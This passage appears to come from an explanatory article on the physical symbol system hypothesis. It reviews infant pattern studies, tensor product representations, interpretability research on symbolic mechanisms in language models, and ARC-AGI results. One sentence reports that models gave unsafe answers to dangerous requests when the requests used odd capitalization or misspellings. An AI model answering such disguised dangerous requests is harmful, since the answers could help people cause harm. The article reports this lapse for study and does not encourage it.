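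In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested whether infants can do better. They played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" from an artificial language. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, as in *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and others heard only ABB, as in *ga ti ti*. Then all of them heard sentences made only of new syllables, some in each pattern, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Each sentence came from a loudspeaker beside a flashing light, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked towards it. Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The researchers got much the same result in a further experiment comparing AAB with ABB, which infants could not tell apart just by noticing that some syllable came twice in a row.

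Since the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables had followed which. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with variables in it. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network that told the patterns apart after practice at judging whether each syllable matched the one before. Marcus answered that whoever marked those judgements right or wrong had supplied the rule. He was right that the practice included the idea of sameness, but infants also come to the laboratory with seven months of experience and whatever evolution has given them. The study is good evidence that people detect abstract patterns very early, but it falls well short of showing that infants have a general system of variables, because detecting a repetition is a small part of what such a system can do.

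Marcus allowed that a network could handle variables, but he claimed that such a network would be implementing them, which brings back Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

### Storing structure in a vector

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by showing how a network could represent structure in its own way. A network represents things as vectors, which are lists of numbers giving the activity of its units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, explains why the obvious way of combining vectors fails. If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, it loses their order, because a sum is the same in any order.

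Smolensky's 1990 solution, the tensor product representation, stores a symbol structure in a vector by multiplying each element by its position and adding the results. In this example, *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1), while the position *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. Multiplying a word by a position means taking each number in the word's vector in turn and multiplying it by each number in the position's vector. This gives a matrix with two rows, separated here by a slash.

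| Step | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Just add the two words | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Multiply the subject word by *subject* | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Multiply the object word by *object* | 0 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| Add the two matrices | 1 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 1 0 |
| Multiply the sum by *subject* | (1, 0) = cats | (0, 1) = dogs |

Simple addition gives (1, 1) for both sentences, so nothing later in the network could be used to work out who is chasing whom. The tensor products give a different matrix for each sentence. The last row of the table shows how to get a word back out. Multiplying each row of the matrix by the vector for *subject*, number by number, and adding up the results for that row gives the vector for the subject. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, which makes (1, 0), the vector for *cats*.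 The object drops out because multiplying the vectors for *subject* and *object* in this way gives zero.

With such simple vectors, the matrix looks like a chart of which word fills which position. In a realistic network, each vector may have hundreds of numbers, and no single number in the total stands for "cats as subject". The words can still be recovered exactly, as long as no position's vector is a combination of the others. A network that worked like this would be systematic, since both sentences use the same vectors and the same operation, and a new word could go into any position immediately.

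Fodor and McLaughlin objected that in a symbol system, the parts of an expression are physically present whenever the expression is, as OPEN and VENT are in the greenhouse computer's list, and so they can affect what happens next. In a tensor product, they argued, the parts can only be recovered. Requiring the parts to be physically present seems too strict. If changing the subject changes the matrix in a predictable way, and later units respond to that change, then the subject affects what happens next, even if it has no separate place in the matrix.

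Productivity is a harder problem because, in the basic scheme, the number of entries multiplies each time one clause goes inside another. If words and positions each take ten entries, a simple clause takes 100 and a clause inside it takes 1,000. A network of fixed size will therefore lose precision or run out of room as sentences become more deeply nested, though people have trouble with such sentences too.

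### Three views of networks and symbols

Smolensky proposed a way for a network to represent structure but left open how real networks and brains do it. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views. The table applies each to human thought and gives its consequence for the necessity claim on the narrow reading.

| View | What it holds | Consequence for necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | The success of neural networks lets symbols be dropped from theories of thought | False |
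| Implementationalism | A network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one | Supported |
| Limitivism | Networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them | False as worded, but close to the truth |

None of the three positions conflicts with the sufficiency claim, since a symbol system might be intelligent even if people are not symbol systems. Rumelhart and McClelland's account of the past tense is eliminativist, Fodor and Pylyshyn are implementationalists, and Smolensky himself is a limitivist. He compared symbolic theories of the mind to Newton's physics, which is very accurate for most purposes but not exact.

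Limitivism is a problem for the hypothesis because Newell and Simon allowed no exceptions, and an approximate symbol system does not meet their definition. Yet a psychologist guided by the hypothesis would still look for roughly the right things, like a doctor guided by the germ theory of disease.

### Networks that pass the old tests

Implementationalists can no longer safely argue, as they could for a long time, that networks without built-in symbols do not behave like people. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared networks with people on three abilities that researchers had long taken as signs of symbols in the mind, and concluded that networks now do comparably well.

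Compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, underlies systematicity. Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, already showed productivity. About 67 percent of its sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data, and they mostly followed English syntax.

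The remaining ability is learning from a few examples, which depends on what a learner tends to assume. A learner told that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string may guess that "3,4 → 5" is valid too, because it continues along the number line. Another may guess "3,4 → 3", because it looks more like the original. Networks used to need far more examples than people do to arrive at rule-like answers. Griffiths and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to meta-learning, in which researchers train a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Such networks can learn a formal language from a small number of examples. They also match people's mistakes better than purely symbolic models do, because people do not follow rules perfectly either.

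However, Fodor and Pylyshyn were partly right about networks. According to Griffiths and colleagues, newer designs alone did not make networks generalize systematically, and even training on perfectly systematic data was not enough. Scale and practice on the right kinds of problem helped. The paper also reports lapses in the language models of the time, such as unsafe answers to dangerous requests that contained odd capitalization or misspellings.

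Griffiths and colleagues explain what role symbols still have by using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind is solving and the steps and representations it uses to solve it. They think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic still describe the problems well. But the old signs no longer show that the mind's steps and representations are symbolic, since networks now produce the same signs. On the narrow reading, the hypothesis is about the steps and representations, so it gains little support from the usefulness of grammar and logic in describing the problems.

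The paper has two important caveats about training. The networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which Griffiths and colleagues count as products of symbolic systems. Large language models also train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that few are much less impressive. Children may therefore start with something these networks lack, possibly a built-in capacity for symbols.

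Neither caveat restores the old argument that symbols are necessary for intelligence. A system could learn from the writings of symbol users without having structured symbols inside it, and a network's need for extra data shows that it learns differently from a child but doesn't show what it ends up with. The behaviour of these networks has undermined one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the charge that networks cannot be systematic enough. It does not weaken the other side, because a network that behaves systematically may have learned to build its own symbols, and the only way to find out is to examine its internal workings.

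## Deep learning: refutation or confirmation?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. People cite the hypothesis on both sides of the argument over whether deep learning can reach general intelligence. Some treat it as a failed prediction, because networks that learn from data overtook programs that people had built out of symbols. Others think it explains why networks will fall short until engineers add symbols to them. Some researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks think the networks have developed symbol processing through training.

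### A failed prediction or a missing ingredient

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, gave the best-known account of the failure in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from the history of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) draw the same lesson for language in *Understanding Large Language Models*, noting that statistical methods tended to outperform expert designs as computers grew more powerful.

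Sutton's history is hard to dispute, and Lenat's decades of writing down common sense fit it well. But Sutton was criticizing hand-built knowledge rather than symbols. He named search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing power, and Deep Blue's search ran over symbol structures. Newell and Simon's hypothesis doesn't specify where a system's symbols come from, so a network that learned its own symbols would fit both Sutton's essay and the hypothesis. The history counts mainly against the way Newell and Simon gathered evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, which was to write intelligent programs by hand.

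Learned systems have improved greatly. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

Gary Marcus, who argued in 2001 that thought needs variables, draws a different conclusion from such successes and favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that networks alone struggle with structured reasoning, cannot guarantee that their outputs obey a rule, and do badly when conditions differ from their training. They think reliable answers about the world require a model of it, so the combination is probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.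 They therefore keep something like Newell and Simon's necessity claim but drop the sufficiency claim.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus goes further, arguing that the industry has already conceded the point. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked. At its centre he found a 3,167-line file, much of it one big if-then structure with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that Claude Code is neurosymbolic and that this, rather than scale, makes it better.

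The file shows that symbolic code surrounds the language model, but not that the code supplies the intelligence. Almost every program has if-then branches, including payroll programs, which nobody would call intelligent. Supporting the stronger claim would require comparing the same model with and without that code. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a logic solver. Their better example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a symbolic deduction engine find geometry proofs together.

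The software around a model can affect its performance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 depended on OpenAI's own test software. The same model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The gap shows that OpenAI's software contributed a lot, but not that its contribution was symbolic. Even the standard software lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

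Those notes matter more for the hypothesis than the if-then file does. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a compact code that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", and it listed which controls performed which operations. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of a world, but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. In this case, though, a trained network produced the symbols rather than an engineer. That supports the view that symbols are useful for general problem solving more than the view that people have to build them in.

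Some researchers find the dispute a distraction. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American, "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." That attitude is sensible for an engineer, but the necessity claim is about what analysis would find inside an intelligent system, and researchers now have some results from such analysis.

### Looking inside the networks

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a vector for each token through many layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one token to another.

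Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied these heads in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used the patterns that Marcus had played to infants, ABA and ABB, but built them from random English words. The model saw two complete examples and had to finish a third, which it did correctly 95 percent of the time. Given "lamp river lamp", "stone cup stone" and "chair moon", for instance, it should answer "chair". Yang and colleagues found groups of heads that do this in three stages:

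1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* label the last word of each example by its role. "Lamp" gets the label A because it repeats the first word.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the next label from the earlier examples. Both ended in A, so the next label is A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word has the label A in the unfinished example and produce "chair".

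The evidence for the labels comes from pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the word plays role A in one and role B in the other. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of the early heads from one prompt into the other, the model's output shifted towards the answer that the other rule required. When they switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, while switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were off.

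These tests used only 20 prompts each, on one model and one simple task. The labels also kept some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three stages.

McCoy and colleagues tested the broader idea that networks learn to store structure as tensor products without being designed to. They chose a scheme for labelling positions, fitted a tensor product equation to a network's vectors, and then replaced those vectors with the equation's. If the network still gives the right answer, the equation has captured the information needed for the task. Small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters still gave the right answer at least 97 percent of the time on average when positions were counted from both ends of the list.

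McCoy and colleagues also examined seven large language models, but looked only at the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, and used a separately trained network to read the words back. This shows the information is present in tensor product form, but not that the models use it. The stronger test involved one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced its vectors for each whole problem in all 25 layers, and average accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

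They could then edit a single part of a structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model outputs −14. Subtracting the product for "3 in this position" and adding the one for "8 in this position" should change the output to −34, and such edits worked 98 percent of the time. Another edit moved an adjective, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average accuracy was 90.3 percent.

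McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's limitivism. The edits usually worked, so the structure affects behaviour, but they failed too often for a true symbol system. This inference is shaky because some failures may come from a slightly wrong equation rather than an inexact network. Another result supports limitivism better. The network that reconstructed sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors at full stops got 71 percent of complex sentences exactly right from those vectors, but 96 percent from the tensor products fitted to them, even though it was trained only on the original vectors. It had apparently learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the original vectors contain in a noisy form.

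### Where the structure comes from

The studies of Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS used fully trained models, so neither could show why the structure appeared. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. To detect symbol-like labels, they took the network's activity at the last word of the example, subtracted the average for role A and added the average for role B, or the reverse. They then measured the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the network gave the other rule's answer.

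| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 words | 5% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the standard design that seemed useful for handling symbols, but flip rates stayed at about 90 percent or higher. Even a plain multilayer network without attention heads reached 100 percent in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

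Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word played only one role, so they could succeed by memorizing the roles. These networks did almost perfectly on similar new problems, with a flip rate near zero. But when the words swapped roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed. A network can evidently do well without symbol-like labels as long as the test resembles its training. This fits a modest form of the necessity claim, that flexible behaviour requires something like symbols but narrow skill doesn't.

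The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B. They applied the rule by a different mechanism, and it is unknown how the plain multilayer network does so. The studies are not fully independent, since Taylor Webb co-wrote the two on the ABA and ABB patterns.

### How far the findings reach

All these tasks were symbolic by design. Turning "chair moon" into "chair" under a rule requires a system to keep track of roles somehow, as do arithmetic and Python. Nobody has run such tests on the situations that interested Dreyfus, such as choosing a present for a child. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that much of language may not be discrete, and suggest that the networks' departures from exact symbols could help them cope with it. So the findings show symbol-like structure in tasks where people already use symbols, but leave open what the networks do elsewhere.

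A further worry is that McCoy and colleagues supplied the schemes of positions themselves, and a sufficiently flexible scheme might fit anything. Their results partly answer this worry, because some schemes fit worse than others. Counting positions only from the left gave a poor fit for networks that reverse lists. A scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours also did worse than counting from both ends, even though it had 729 possible positions instead of 21. Still, a scheme that fits may contain distinctions that the network lacks. The method also cannot distinguish tensor products from other major ways of storing symbols in vectors, because all of them are special cases of the same equation.

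The most serious difficulty concerns new combinations. In a 2020 study that McCoy and colleagues discuss, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. The greenhouse computer, by contrast, can put VENT into any cell of any list from the start. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, finding parts and positions inside a network doesn't establish systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which was supposed to follow from how a mind is built.

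### A language model against the five conditions

Newell and Simon's definition allows a more direct check. In the table, "alone" means the network produces one token from the text it has received. In the last column, the network can also write out its reasoning, store files and run code.

| Condition | The network alone | With written reasoning, memory and code |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol may designate any expression | Partly. One label can stand for whatever word fills the role, but the tests covered only single words. | Yes. A name in a note or program can stand for any text or data. |
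| Some expression designates every process | Partly. A word such as "translate" sets off a process, but many inner processes have no name that the network can use. | Mostly. The system can name and run any program it writes, but still not every process inside the network. |
| The system can build and change any expression | No. It has a fixed number of layers and cannot go back to revise its vectors for earlier tokens. | Yes. It can write, edit and delete text. |
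| Expressions are stable | Only while it works on one text. | Yes. A file stays as it is until something changes it. |
| The number of expressions is essentially unbounded | No. Its vectors have a fixed size and it can take in only so much text. | Yes, in the sense in which this is true of any computer. |

On the narrow reading, the network alone is not a physical symbol system. The edits to GPT-OSS don't change this, because researchers made them from outside, and the definition requires the system to change its own expressions. With its aids, the model comes about as close to the definition as an ordinary computer does. This shows little about the model, since a computer with Python would pass without one, so the important question is whether the intelligence depends on the symbols.

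Keller and Eisenmann report that written reasoning improves language models' performance on tasks involving logic and relations. Astra's notes also satisfy Newell and Simon's notion of designation, because the entries for the controls let the model act on the game. But a defender of the hypothesis cannot just count the notes as part of the system, because Newell and Simon thought of human beings as symbol systems even without external notes. If a network could show general intelligence without written reasoning or other aids, and analysis found only approximate symbols in it, the necessity claim would be false as worded. Today's strongest systems write out their reasoning, so their success doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

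### Symbols without a network

Deep learning has also changed what counts as impressive evidence for the sufficiency claim. Every success of a language model supports the claim on the broad reading, because the model runs on a digital computer, but the narrow reading requires success from a program that works on structured symbols without a neural network.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a recent puzzle-solving system. It was tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance. AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after"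 grid. It varies its candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by built-in detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting. This is close to what Newell and Simon meant by heuristic search.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public set |
| Third place, 2025 | 12.6% | private set |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | 24.0% | private set |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | 31.53% | contest leaderboard |
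| Fields Model, the 2026 winner | 91.25% | private set |

The 2025 scores come from ARC Prize. The 2026 score comes from Faisal (2026), who reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent. Scores on different puzzle sets are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide doesn't depend on the choice of puzzles. AlexNot's strength is its low cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, for about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

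The 13 percent score shows that a purely symbolic program can solve some problems whose rules its programmers did not foresee, which is more than the Logic Theorist showed. But it only weakly supports the claim that symbols suffice for *general* intelligence. Newell and Simon could reply that a better-organized program would score higher, but after fifty years that reply is less convincing. Case and Danger instead write that the field should not return to purely symbolic AI, and they take the combined score as a sign that networks and symbols work better together.

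In 2023, Paul Rosenbloom, who developed the Soar model of the mind with Newell and John Laird, drew a similar conclusion about the hypothesis itself. He argued that work on neural networks and on models of the whole mind had weakened it, and that nobody had found a satisfactory replacement. He proposed replacing physical symbol systems with hybrid symbol systems. His revision redefines a symbol as an atom or a placeholder, which he hoped would narrow the gap between symbolic and neural approaches. He also offered a companion hypothesis about the architecture of minds.

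A hybrid version of the hypothesis fits the evidence better than the original, because the networks researchers have examined contain structure that is only partly symbolic. But the revision risks the fault that Touretzky and Pomerleau found in Simon's later writing. If the new definition of a symbol system admits every neural network, no intelligent machine could count against the hypothesis. To remain an empirical claim like the one Newell and Simon made in 1975, it has to exclude some system that someone might build.
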